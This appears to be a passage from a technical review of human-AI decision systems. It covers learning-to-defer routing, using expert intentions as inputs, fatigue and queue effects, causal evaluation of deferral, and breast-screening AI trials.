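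*Bandits with Unobserved Confounders* (Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl, 2015) illustrates the idea with a casino. Gamblers choose between two slot machines, and their choice depends on whether they are drunk and whether a machine's lights are blinking. The casino knows this and sets the payouts so that whichever machine a gambler prefers is the worse one at that moment. Gamblers who choose for themselves win 15% of the time. When inspectors assign gamblers to machines at random, they find a win rate of 30% on both, the legal minimum. By the paper's payout table, a gambler who always played the machine they didn't prefer would win 45% of the time.

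Neither the gamblers' records nor the inspectors' experiment reveals this, because each shows two equally good machines. The useful comparison is between the machines for people who intend to play a particular one. In the notation used here, if the human intends action a′ in a case with record x, the system should choose the action a with the highest value of

E[Y(a) | X = x, intended action = a′].

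Ordinary records give this average only when a and a′ are the same, since people usually did what they intended. Bareinboim and colleagues propose finding the other averages by stopping each person just before they act, recording the intended action, and then choosing the actual action at random.

When there are only two actions, a hospital can also combine its old records with an ordinary randomised trial. The doctor with a skill of 0.2 treats half of all patients. Her treated patients average 0.4 and her untreated patients average 0.2. A trial shows that treating everyone averages 1. The patients she left untreated would therefore have averaged 1.6 with the drug, because ½ × 0.4 + ½ × 1.6 = 1. The same arithmetic gives the other missing number:

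| | Average if treated | Average if not treated |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor intends to treat | 0.4 (from records) | 0.8 (calculated) |
| Doctor does not intend to treat | 1.6 (calculated) | 0.2 (from records) |

In both rows, the better action is the one she doesn't intend. The calculation works only if the trial and the records cover the same kind of patients and the doctor's habits haven't changed. It fails with three or more drugs. The trial would show how patients fare on drug A overall, but that gives only one equation for two unknowns: the average result on A for patients whom doctors had given B, and the same average for those they had given C.

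Bareinboim and colleagues tested their approach in simulations of 1,000 plays. A standard learning method that ignored the gamblers' intentions won about 150 fewer times than the best possible strategy. Using the machine each gambler intended to play as an input reduced that gap to 11, and also starting with the gamblers' past results reduced it to about 1.

### When the human can be left out

Zhang and Bareinboim (2022), in *Can Humans Be out of the Loop?*, extend this to sequences of decisions. They prove that the best policy that uses the human's intended action is never worse than the best one that ignores it, and that the system can drop the human without loss if the human's choices depend only on facts the system has. The doctor who reacts only to age and oxygen level has nothing to add to a system that already knows the best policy for X.

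They then conclude that human advice is indispensable if the human's choices reflect hidden facts. This is too strong. The choices of the doctor with a skill of 0.6 depend on whether the patient has excess fluid, but the best action is to treat the patient whatever the doctor says.

In their main simulation, a physician repeatedly decides whether to give a patient a drug. The physician knows the patient's hormone level, mood and wealth, but privacy rules let the system see only the hormone level. The average rewards were 19.2 for the physician, 49.2 for random treatment and 50.2 for a system that learned without the physician. A system that also saw the physician's intended action reached 79.2, and its best policy was always to do the opposite of what the physician intended.

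Consultation takes time, so Zhang and Bareinboim also limited how often the system could consult the physician. Consulting at up to 10%, 50% and 90% of visits captured about 11%, 46% and 88% of the possible gain. The gain rose almost in proportion because knowing the physician's choice raised the chance of a healthy visit by 30 percentage points at both hormone levels. Limited consultation captures a larger share of the gain when the human's judgement matters more in some cases than in others. *When Should Humans Step In?* (Tan, Sagan and colleagues, 2026) similarly treats human judgements as information that takes resources to obtain and that a system should seek where it matters most for the final decision.

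### Superoptimal rules

Statisticians usually call a treatment rule optimal if no other rule based on the recorded facts does better. In *Optimal regimes for algorithm-assisted human decision-making*, Stensrud, Laurendeau and Sarvet (2024) study rules that also use the human's choice, meaning the treatment the patient would have received without the rule. They call the best of these rules superoptimal because it can do better than the optimal rule. It can't do worse than the optimal rule or the human, since the rules it is chosen from include the optimal rule itself and the rule of always following the human's choice.

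The superoptimal rule improves on the ordinary optimal one only when there is unmeasured confounding, but the benefit can then be considerable. *Optimal regimes for algorithm-assisted human decision-making* also shows that with two treatments, estimating the value of a superoptimal rule from non-experimental data requires the same assumptions as estimating the value of an ordinary one. The table above illustrates why, since a hospital that knows the averages for treating everyone and treating no one can calculate the rest. But if doctors responded to facts missing from the records, the records alone do not supply those two averages, and the hospital still needs a trial or a further assumption.

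With two actions and a yes-or-no answer from the doctor, a superoptimal rule can do only four things for a given kind of record: treat everyone, treat no one, follow the doctor, or do the opposite of what she says. A router with a good algorithm can already do the first three. Using the doctor's answer as an input therefore beats deferral only if she is wrong so often that reversing her choice gives better results, which in the worked case means a skill below 1/3.

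Few real experts are likely to be that consistently wrong. Many of the judges and doctors in the previous section did worse than a simple rule, but that doesn't mean reversing their decisions would have helped. The doctor with a skill of 0.6, for example, does worse than a simple rule, yet reversing her choices would reduce her average from 0.9 to 0.6. In the casino and in Zhang and Bareinboim's simulation, reversal works because the researchers designed the payoffs that way.

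Asking the human for a fuller answer is more promising. Suppose the doctor with a skill of 0.6 gets a clear view of the neck veins in a quarter of patients and is right about 90% of them. She guesses on the rest and is right half the time. Always deferring to her averages 0.9, and treating everyone averages 1. If she also reports whether she had a clear view, the system can follow her when she did and treat everyone else, which averages ¼ × 1.35 + ¾ × 1 = 1.09. A router can't do this because the record doesn't show how clearly she will see the veins.

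### Why intentions are hard to record

A doctor who knows that an algorithm will make the decision has little reason to think carefully about what she would do. *Optimal sequential decision-making with initiation regimes* (Laurendeau, Sarvet and Stensrud, 2026) adds that her answers may become less reliable if the system keeps contradicting them. Reversal is especially fragile because, if the doctor with a skill of 0.2 realises that the system reverses her answers, she can get her way by saying the opposite of what she wants. Patients will then average 0.3 again.

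Their solution is to let the human make real decisions first. In an initiation regime, the system follows the human until switching to the algorithm becomes more beneficial. The algorithm then uses the human's earlier choices as clues. Suppose a breathless patient needs a decision on two successive days, and nobody can tell by the second day whether the first choice worked. The doctor with a skill of 0.8 decides on the first day, and the algorithm repeats her choice on the second. Patients average 1.2 on each day, the same as if she decided both times, but she sees them only once.

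The switch can come at a different time for each patient. The best initiation regime does at least as well as the human alone or the best algorithm alone, because never switching and switching at the start are both allowed. Estimating it requires data that trials rarely collect. One example is a trial that randomised 630 people with chronic back pain to one of two treatments and, three months later, to one of two others. The trial did not record what their physicians would have recommended, so Laurendeau and colleagues consider adding hypothetical records of 1,000 patients whose physicians chose the treatments.

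### When the human decides after seeing the AI's output

Many systems reverse these roles, so that the AI gives a prediction or recommendation and a person makes the decision. Early results were poor. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human-AI Complementarity* (2024) cites a 2021 review of 53 articles that each compared people alone, an algorithm alone, and people with the algorithm's help. People with help did best in only 16. A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone found, as mentioned in the first section, that human-AI teams do worse on average than the better of the two alone. The experiments in both reviews predate current AI models, but newer work suggests that the failures have causes that better models don't automatically remove.

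One difficulty exists even for a perfectly rational person. Suppose a doctor and an AI each estimate a patient's chance of having a condition. Each answers 60% for half of the patients and 40% for the others, and all four pairs of answers are equally common. Both are calibrated, which means that 60% of the patients to whom they give a 60% chance have the condition, and likewise for 40%. Two hospitals could fit this description:

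| Estimates | Patients with the condition, hospital A | Patients with the condition, hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Both 60% | 40% | 100% |
| One 60%, the other 40% | 80% | 20% |
| Both 40% | 0% | 60% |

In both hospitals, the doctor and the AI are each right 60% of the time on their own. A rule that accepts their verdict when they agree and diagnoses the condition when they disagree is right 75% of the time in hospital A but only 45% in hospital B. If the rule instead rules out the condition when they disagree, it is right 45% of the time in hospital A and 75% in hospital B. The doctor's and the AI's separate accuracy rates are therefore not enough to choose between the two rules.

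Peng, Garg and Kleinberg prove a general result of this kind in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (2025). As Amin and colleagues summarise it, without data on how the predictions vary together, no combination is guaranteed to beat each party's calibrated predictions, except under restrictive conditions. The hospital can avoid this problem by recording both estimates and the outcome for the same patients.

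### The value of advice and its misuse

People may also combine the information badly. Amin and colleagues prove that, for squared error and similar measures,

improvement from AI advice = value of the AI's information − loss from misusing it.

The value of the AI's estimate is what a perfect decision-maker would gain by adding it to what the human already knows. If the loss from misusing the estimate is larger than this gain, showing it makes decisions worse.

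They apply this to their model of people who double-count shared clues. Suppose a doctor uses 30 clues, and general knowledge available to everyone is worth another 30. Two thirds of the AI's clues are ones the doctor already uses. By their formulas, the expected squared errors are as follows, with lower numbers better:

| Clues the AI uses | Doctor alone | AI alone | Doctor who double-counts | Perfect combination |
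|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| 30 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| 45 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.40 |

The weakest AI has useful information, but the doctor would do better without seeing it. The doctor and the middle AI do better together than either does alone, although double-counting loses more than half of the possible gain. The strongest AI uses all of the doctor's clues and 15 more, so it should decide alone.

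Which of these happens depends largely on the share of the AI's clues that the doctor already has. Even weak advice helps when that share is below half, but weak advice does harm when it is above half. In this example, once the share exceeds three quarters, the doctor with advice never beats both the doctor alone and the AI alone. Advice is therefore safest when the human knows mainly things the AI doesn't, as with the neck veins. The model assumes one particular mistake, but Amin and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which AI predictions worsened radiologists' diagnoses in some circumstances because the radiologists combined the information imperfectly.

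### Shared errors

In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) ask when a person can safely use an AI whose accuracy they don't know. They assume the person knows how the AI's estimates vary with their own, but not how closely the AI's estimates track the truth. If the person's errors and the AI's errors are uncorrelated or negatively correlated, and the AI is at least somewhat informative, some rule for using the AI's estimate is guaranteed to improve on the person's own. When the AI tends to err high where the person errs low, a disagreement is evidence of the person's mistake.

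If the errors are positively correlated, a guaranteed improvement requires that

γ < δ × (share of the variation in the human's estimates that is error).

Here γ is the largest plausible covariance between the two sets of errors, and δ is the smallest plausible covariance between the AI's estimates and the truth. If δ is 0.5 and the share is 0.2, γ must be below 0.1. A more accurate human has a smaller share of error, so the condition is harder to meet for exactly the experts whom a hospital would most want to keep. (This γ has nothing to do with the Γ that limits hidden confounding.)

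Byun and Wilder compared people's forecasts with those of GPT-5 and a smaller version of it. Human and model errors had a correlation of 0.96 on questions about future events and 0.22 on the results of 43 social-science experiments. Some of the higher correlation may come from the events themselves. Two forecasters who both give an event a 50% chance make the same error whether or not it happens, even if they relied on different evidence.

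The researchers also tried prompts that told the model to argue against the obvious answer or look for what others had missed. Only one of 12 combinations of prompt and task made the correlation negative. In that test, combining the forecasts reduced the average squared error from 0.0052 to 0.0049. Newer models may behave differently, but greater accuracy alone would not necessarily make their errors less like people's.

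### Choosing when to show advice

If advice helps in some cases and harms in others, a system can learn when to show it. Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026), in *Should I Stay or Should I Show?*, define the value of showing advice in a case with record x as

(human's expected error without advice) − (human's expected error with advice).

The best rule is to show advice wherever this value is positive, starting with the largest values if there is a limit on how often the system may show it. Learning these values requires data on decisions made with and without advice in similar cases. Among cases with the same recorded facts, who gets advice must be effectively random, and the people who get it must be comparable to those who don't.

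When people classified emails as legitimate or fraudulent, they were right about 79% of the time without AI advice and 76% with it. Showing advice only for the 30% of emails where the learned rule predicted the most benefit raised accuracy to about 81%. The test set had only 200 emails, so the gain over no advice was about four emails. For noisy photographs, advice raised accuracy from 77% to 85%, and selective advice raised it to 86% at most.

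Giacchetta and colleagues then ran two experiments with 545 participants to compare advice chosen by the system with advice that people requested themselves. System-chosen advice led to higher accuracy on the photographs (80% versus 77%) but made no significant difference on the emails (82% versus 83%). On the emails, participants followed 96% of requested advice but only 85% of unrequested advice.

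The researchers also calculated that accuracy on the emails would have risen from 82% to 85% if the AI's answer had replaced the participant's wherever the system showed advice. That arrangement is a router, since the AI decides some cases and a person decides the others. In this task, it would have worked better than asking people to weigh the AI's advice. But the participants had no private information comparable to a doctor's view of the patient, so the result may not apply to experts who do.

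### When to route and when to combine

Routing cases takes less data than using the human's answer as an input, because it requires only the human's and the algorithm's average results for each kind of record. A rule that uses the human's answer requires the result of every action for each answer the human might give, within each kind of record. The example of the two hospitals shows what can go wrong without this more detailed data.

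Routing can also save the expert's time without worsening results. In the earlier example with a sensor that is right 80% of the time, the hospital treated every patient with a positive reading and sent the others to the doctor with a skill of 0.8. Patients averaged 1.28. Someone who combined the reading and the doctor's opinion perfectly would treat everyone except patients for whom both were negative. The same patients would be treated, with the same average, but the doctor would have to see twice as many.

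Using the human's judgement as an input is better than handing over the case when the human notices useful things but acts on them badly, or can say how sure they are. It also helps more when there are several possible actions, because the human's choice might rule out one of them without identifying the best. These benefits depend on honest answers and on a trial or reliable outcome data that show how to interpret them. Without such answers and evidence, a hospital whose doctors already decide well has little reason to do more than choose which cases to hand over to them.

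A system can also hand over the case and give the human extra information. In *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026), the system chooses an expert for each case and what extra information, if any, that expert receives. It picks the pair with the lowest expected error plus fees. Suppose one doctor errs in 20% of cases, and another errs in 25% without the AI's reading and 10% with it. If the fee for the reading is equivalent to five percentage points of error, the system should give the second doctor the case and the reading, for a total of 15 points. A router that compared the doctors without the reading would choose the first.

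## What changes once the system is in use

A router uses cases that people handled before it existed to estimate how well they decide. Those estimates hold only if the people who receive deferred cases still decide as they did then. The router can change how they decide, because it affects which cases they see, how many they receive and how long each one waits.

### A different mix of cases

Deferral tends to leave people with the harder cases. Suppose a radiologist gets 95% of easy X-rays right and 70% of hard ones, and reads equal numbers of both. Her average is 82.5%, but it will fall to 70% once the algorithm handles all the easy ones. A router that estimates her accuracy separately for each kind of X-ray already accounts for this drop. But she may also read the same kind of X-ray differently once she knows that a system chose it for her, and the router's estimates don't account for that.

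Knowing what an AI concluded can affect how carefully people look. In Germany's breast-screening programme, radiologists spent less time on mammograms that an AI had tagged as normal, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. A deferral instead suggests that something about the case is unusual, which is often correct. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *Too Much of the Same*, trained three published deferral methods on chest X-rays, about 3% of which showed a collapsed lung. When the systems deferred 10% of new X-rays, they deferred 38–48% of those with a collapsed lung. If the condition was equally rare in the new X-rays, 12–16% of the deferred ones showed it. A radiologist who still expected to find it in only 3% of the deferred X-rays would probably clear too many of them.

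Expectations can also mislead people in the other direction. Pesenti and colleagues asked 226 people to judge whether galaxies were smooth. Each person saw 150 images from a set that one of the methods had deferred. Smooth galaxies made up 10%, 50% or 90% of the images, depending on the group, and participants got 79%, 72% and 62% of them right, respectively. The 90% group got 86% of the other galaxies right, so its average accuracy across the two classes was 74%, almost the same as the 50% group's 75%. Participants in the 90% group could still tell the galaxies apart, but they answered "smooth" too rarely. Because most of their images showed smooth galaxies, their overall accuracy was only 65%.

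Participants probably expected a more even mix and, after a long run of identical answers, switched when they shouldn't have. In airport screening and mammography, people more often make the opposite mistake and miss rare targets. The participants were not experts and got no feedback, so radiologists may respond differently. Pesenti and colleagues suggest telling people that the mix of deferred cases may be uneven. Such a warning takes little effort, and it matters more if the system later retrains on people's answers, because it would then learn their mistakes as correct labels.

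### Tiredness and drift

*Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. The share of healthy cases they correctly cleared fell from 82.7% early in the morning to 71.7% by late morning. A router that relied on their average would defer to them too rarely at first and too often later.

Mou and colleagues changed the deferral rule for classification so that the human's accuracy can vary over time. The system may then defer an X-ray early in a session but classify the same one itself later. One version of their method learns a separate deferral output for each position in a working session. The second uses a network that retains information from earlier cases and is told whether the human's last checked answer was right. They tested both on small photographs, with simulated experts whose accuracy followed that of three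 real annotators. The second version raised the system's accuracy from 90.4% to 93.7%, from 91.5% to 93.7% and from 93.9% to 94.8%. Replaying the annotators' real answers gave similar gains, although the smallest could be due to chance. Withholding all feedback about the expert lowered accuracy by at most 0.36 points, so most of the gain came from learning the usual pattern of decline.

*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) models the tiredness a router causes by sending cases to a person, which makes planning ahead worthwhile. Suppose an algorithm gets 85% of ten morning cases and 60% of ten afternoon cases right. A doctor gets 90% right among the first ten cases she sees in a day and 65% after that. A router that considers one case at a time sends her all twenty, because she is more accurate than the algorithm on each, and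 an average of 15.5 decisions are right. If the algorithm handles the morning cases and she handles the afternoon ones, the average rises to 8.5 + 9 = 17.5.

Zhang and colleagues' method, FALCON, gives the router a count of the cases it has already deferred that day. It trains the router by trial and error on simulated days, with a penalty for deferring more or less than a chosen share of cases. FALCON outperformed existing methods on four datasets and also worked with simulated experts whose fatigue patterns were new to it. But the simulated experts' errors depended only on how many cases they had seen, not on how hard those cases were, and the experts recovered only overnight.

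In Mou and colleagues' simulations, by contrast, experts tire as time passes, regardless of how many cases the router sends them. If the doctor in the example tires that way, she will get only 65% of the afternoon cases right even if the router holds cases back earlier, so it should send her all twenty. A hospital therefore has to find out whether the decline comes from hours worked or cases seen. It also has to keep checking, since it learns about the doctor's accuracy only from the cases she receives. A system that stops deferring to a tired doctor cannot detect that she has recovered, so Mou and colleagues suggest still deferring to her occasionally.

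### Limited time and queues

Even a doctor who never tires has limited time. Suppose 100 cases arrive and there is room to defer 20:

| Kind of case | Number | Algorithm right | Human right | Gain per deferred case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 52% | 55% | 0.03 |
| B | 15 | 60% | 50% | −0.10 |
| C | 15 | 70% | 90% | 0.20 |
| D | 10 | 80% | 92% | 0.12 |
| E | 50 | 97% | 95% | −0.02 |

The algorithm alone gets an average of 81.2 cases right. If the hospital ranks cases by the algorithm's uncertainty, it defers all of A and ten of B, and the average falls to 80.5. If it ranks them by expected gain, it defers all of C and five of D, and the average rises to 84.8. Ranking by uncertainty, like Chow's rule, doesn't account for how well people would do.

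Limited room also sets the cost c in the general rule. Deferring one more case would displace a case of kind D, so c is 0.12. With room for 35 cases, the hospital could defer every case with a positive gain, and c would be zero. If cases take different amounts of time, the hospital should rank them by gain per minute. A case of kind D that took half as long as one of kind C would then rank above it.

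Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, criticise a similar reliance on borderline cases at social media platforms. Facebook reported 60 billion posts a month in 2023 and had about 15,000 reviewers. Platforms typically send posts for review if their expected harm is close to the point where removal becomes worthwhile. But suppose that posts of one type have a harm of either 0.1 or −0.1, with equal probability, where a negative number means the post is worth keeping. Their expected harm is zero, yet leaving them all online does only 0.05 more harm per post than perfect review. Posts of another type have a harm of −1 with probability 0.8 and 2 with probability 0.2. Their expected harm is −0.4, so they aren't borderline, but reviewers should see them first because leaving them all online does 0.4 more harm per post than perfect review.

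Cases usually arrive one at a time, so the decision to defer also depends on who is already waiting. Under Lykouris and Weng's rule, a post goes to review if the expected loss without review exceeds an estimate of the delay it would cause, based on how many similar posts are in the queue. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, derive the best rule for a language model that answers questions and can pass them to experts. The system should defer when the model's chance of being right is below

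1 − (cost of deferring) / (cost of a wrong answer).

Suppose a wrong answer carries a penalty of 1, an expert's review carries 0.1, and each period of waiting carries 0.02. If the wait is two periods, the penalty for deferring is 0.14, so the system should defer if the model's chance of being right is below 86%. If the wait is 20 periods, the penalty is 0.5 and the threshold drops to 50%. The full rule also counts the delay that each deferred question causes for later ones. In a test on medical exam questions, allowing for the queue made no difference when experts kept up with demand, but it was essential for keeping the total penalty low when they did not.

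The queue also affects learning, because the system can't check the model's answer until an expert reviews the question. If the system overestimates the model's accuracy early on, it stops deferring and never gets the answers that would correct the estimate. Saketos and colleagues therefore use the lowest accuracy that is plausible given the reviews so far, so the system defers more when it has few reviews. Lykouris and Weng set aside some reviews for posts whose labels would help classify later ones, but allow only one such post in the queue at a time.

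Both papers assume that human reviewers are always right. If that were true, the gain from deferring a case in the table would equal the algorithm's chance of being wrong, and the two rankings would be identical. The papers' rules for handling queues are useful, but a hospital whose doctors make mistakes would have to use the expected gain from deferral in those rules instead of the algorithm's expected loss.

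### A different human

The doctor who receives a case may not be the one whose decisions are in the records. In the worked case, a router that learned from the doctor with a skill of 0.8 defers every patient. If a doctor with a skill of 0.6 takes over, the average falls from 1.2 to 0.9, which is below the 1 that the algorithm would have achieved.

Some methods adapt the router to a new person using a small sample of that person's answers. Zhang and colleagues describe two of them. L2D-Pop bases deferral directly on the sample, while EA-L2D first uses it to estimate the person's expertise in each class. With treatment decisions, the hospital can use only patients' outcomes and may need many more cases. In the worked case, after about 56 patients, the average for the doctor with a skill of 0.8 would be two standard errors above the algorithm's known average of 1. It would take about 276 patients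 to show equally clearly that the doctor with a skill of 0.6 does worse than the algorithm.

A team with changing shifts needs a method that can adapt to whoever is available. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that estimates each person's chance of being right, then assigns a batch of cases at once, within each person's workload limit. Suppose two analysts, Ana and Ben, each have time for one of two cases. Ana would get the first case right with probability 0.95 and the second with probability 0.9. Ben's probabilities are 0.9 and 0.6. Giving Ana the first case because she is better at it leaves Ben the second, for an average of 1.55 correct decisions. Swapping the cases raises this to 1.8. In fraud detection tests with teams of nine simulated analysts, the method reduced the cost of mistakes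 by an average of 8.4%.

Alves and colleagues also object to training the classifier and router together, because if people are away, the classifier has to decide the cases it learned to neglect. A hospital with unreliable staffing may therefore prefer a classifier trained on all cases, even if joint training gives better results when everyone is at work.

### Measuring the benefit of a running system

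*A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems* (Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues, 2024) points out that a system's overall accuracy doesn't directly show the effect of deferral. If people are right 20 percentage points more often than the algorithm on the 10% of cases they receive, overall accuracy rises by only two points. When the system logs the algorithm's answer for each deferred case and the correct answer later becomes known, evaluators can calculate the effect on those cases by subtracting the algorithm's accuracy from the human's.

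On chest X-rays, Palomba and colleagues estimated a gain of about 21 points when the system deferred 20% of cases. The gain was about 26 points for men, but smaller and not statistically distinguishable from zero for women. The uncertain estimate for women doesn't show that their gain was zero, or that it differed from the men's, so the paper's conclusion that deferral benefited men but not women is too strong. But the possible disparity is a good reason to measure the effect separately for each group.

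In a treatment decision, a log of the algorithm's answer still lacks the outcome of the action not taken. When the algorithm's result is missing, Palomba and colleagues use regression discontinuity, which compares cases just above and just below the deferral threshold.

Suppose the router gives each patient a score and defers those with at least 0.5. Patients with scores of 0.49 and 0.51 should be nearly alike, even in U, because the router doesn't use U. If the average outcome is 1.2 just above the threshold and 1.1 just below it, deferral improves the average outcome by about 0.1 for patients at the threshold. The hospital should then consider deferring more cases. The comparison doesn't measure the gain for patients with a score of 0.9, and it fails if something else changes at 0.5, such as an extra blood test for everyone above it. It also needs many cases near the threshold. In Palomba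 and colleagues' tests on real datasets, most estimates were not statistically distinguishable from zero.

Randomised routing gives a more complete answer. The hospital assigns some patients with the same kind of record to the doctor or the algorithm by lottery, and compares their outcomes. For each kind of record in the lottery, this gives the doctor's average result minus the algorithm's, which the general rule compares with c. The lottery balances hidden facts between the two groups, so the hospital doesn't need to choose Γ. In the worked case, the true difference of 0.2 would reach two standard errors with about 156 patients in each group.

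The lottery also helps with policies it doesn't test. In the worked case, treating everyone appears to average 1.6 in the old records, while a large enough lottery would show that it averages 1. Hidden confounding can explain that difference only if Γ is at least 4, by the worst-case formula from earlier. The hospital can now use this minimum when it estimates from the old records the value of another policy, such as treating no one. It still has to judge how much larger Γ could be, and whether the same minimum applies to other kinds of record.

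Palomba and colleagues consider random deferral impractical. That is a reasonable objection to randomising every case, but a hospital can randomise only a small share of cases in which it doesn't know whether the AI or the clinician decides better. Randomising is also easiest to justify ethically in those cases.

Both regression discontinuity and a lottery over individual cases assume that sending one case to the doctor doesn't affect the results of others. Tiredness and queues break this assumption. If each extra case makes the doctor slightly worse at the rest, comparing individual patients will miss part of the harm. Randomising whole shifts would capture it, because the hospital could compare all patients on shifts with more deferral to all patients on shifts with less. But collecting enough data would take much longer.

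### Comparing two rules before switching

A hospital may want to compare a new decision rule with its current practice before anyone uses it. *Predictive Performance Comparison of Decision Policies Under Confounding* (Guerdan, Coston and colleagues, 2024) shows that the hospital can ignore much of the uncertainty about missing outcomes, because it affects both equally.

Suppose doctors tested 400 of 1,000 patients for a disease, and the hospital knows who had it only among those 400. A new rule would test 300 of the same patients and 100 others. The right decision is to test a patient who is ill and not test one who is healthy. Among the 100 patients whom only the doctors tested, 20 were ill, so the new rule would make 60 more right decisions in that group than the doctors did.

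If the hospital works out a range for each rule's accuracy separately, the 600 patients with unknown results widen both ranges. The new rule could then be anywhere from 54 points less accurate than the doctors to 66 points more accurate. But neither the doctors nor the new rule would test 500 of those patients, so both are right or wrong about them together. The comparison is uncertain only for the 100 patients whom the new rule alone would test. This narrows the range to between 4 points less accurate and 16 points more accurate, without any assumption about hidden confounding.

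An assumption about Γ can narrow the range further. The method also works with other assumptions, such as the bail studies' assumption that cases are assigned almost at random to strict and lenient decision-makers. For a deferral system, the same reasoning removes the uncertainty about every deferred case, but only if doctors decide those cases as they did before.

### Trials in breast screening

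*AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026) reports a large prospective test of a system in which AI alone decides some cases and people decide the rest. The study included 31,301 women in Córdoba, Spain, who had screening mammograms between March 2022 and January 2024. The researchers used two strategies to read every woman's mammogram. In the standard one, two radiologists read each mammogram independently. In the other, the AI classified low-risk mammograms as normal, and two radiologists read the rest with the AI's help.

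| | Standard reading | AI strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected per 1,000 women | 6.3 | 7.3 |
| Women recalled for more tests | 4.8% | 5.5% |
| Radiologists' reading workload | 100% | 36.4% |

The recall rates come from *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026), a summary by ScreenPoint Medical, which makes the AI. Recalls rose enough that the AI strategy failed the trial's test of being no worse than standard reading on this measure. Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* reports that it passed, but the trial's abstract states that it failed.

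The company also reports that the AI strategy missed 11 cancers and standard reading missed 54. The difference of 43 is larger than the roughly 30 extra cancers the detection rates imply, so the two sets of figures probably come from different ways of counting cancers. Radiologists also had the AI's help with the mammograms they read, so the trial doesn't show how much of the extra detection came from routing and how much from that help.

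Because every woman also had a standard reading, the trial could test the AI strategy without anyone's safety depending on it. For the same reason, it could not show what would happen to women whose mammograms no radiologist had read. Cancers that both strategies missed would not help to compare them.

The MASAI trial in Sweden tested a more cautious system in a randomised comparison of more than 100,000 women. The AI assigned low- and intermediate-risk mammograms to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two, as described in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. ICT&Health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) reports a 44% lower reading workload and 29% more cancers detected. Between screenings, 1.55 cancers appeared per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. This is good evidence that the system did not save time by missing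 more cancers, but at least one radiologist still read every mammogram.

*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of work published from 2015 to 2025, concludes that the evidence supports AI as a second reader but not as an autonomous replacement for radiologists. The Córdoba results appeared after that period and strengthen the case for letting AI close low-risk cases. They are weaker evidence about situations where the human has information the AI lacks, since radiologists and AI mostly work from the same images.

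The review also warns that AI's accuracy varies too much between settings for a new programme to rely on the average. For example, *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that Google's system performed well on 115,973 past mammograms from five British screening services. Researchers then ran it on 9,266 new cases at 12 sites, without letting it affect care, and had to recalibrate its decision threshold because the new cases differed from the earlier ones.
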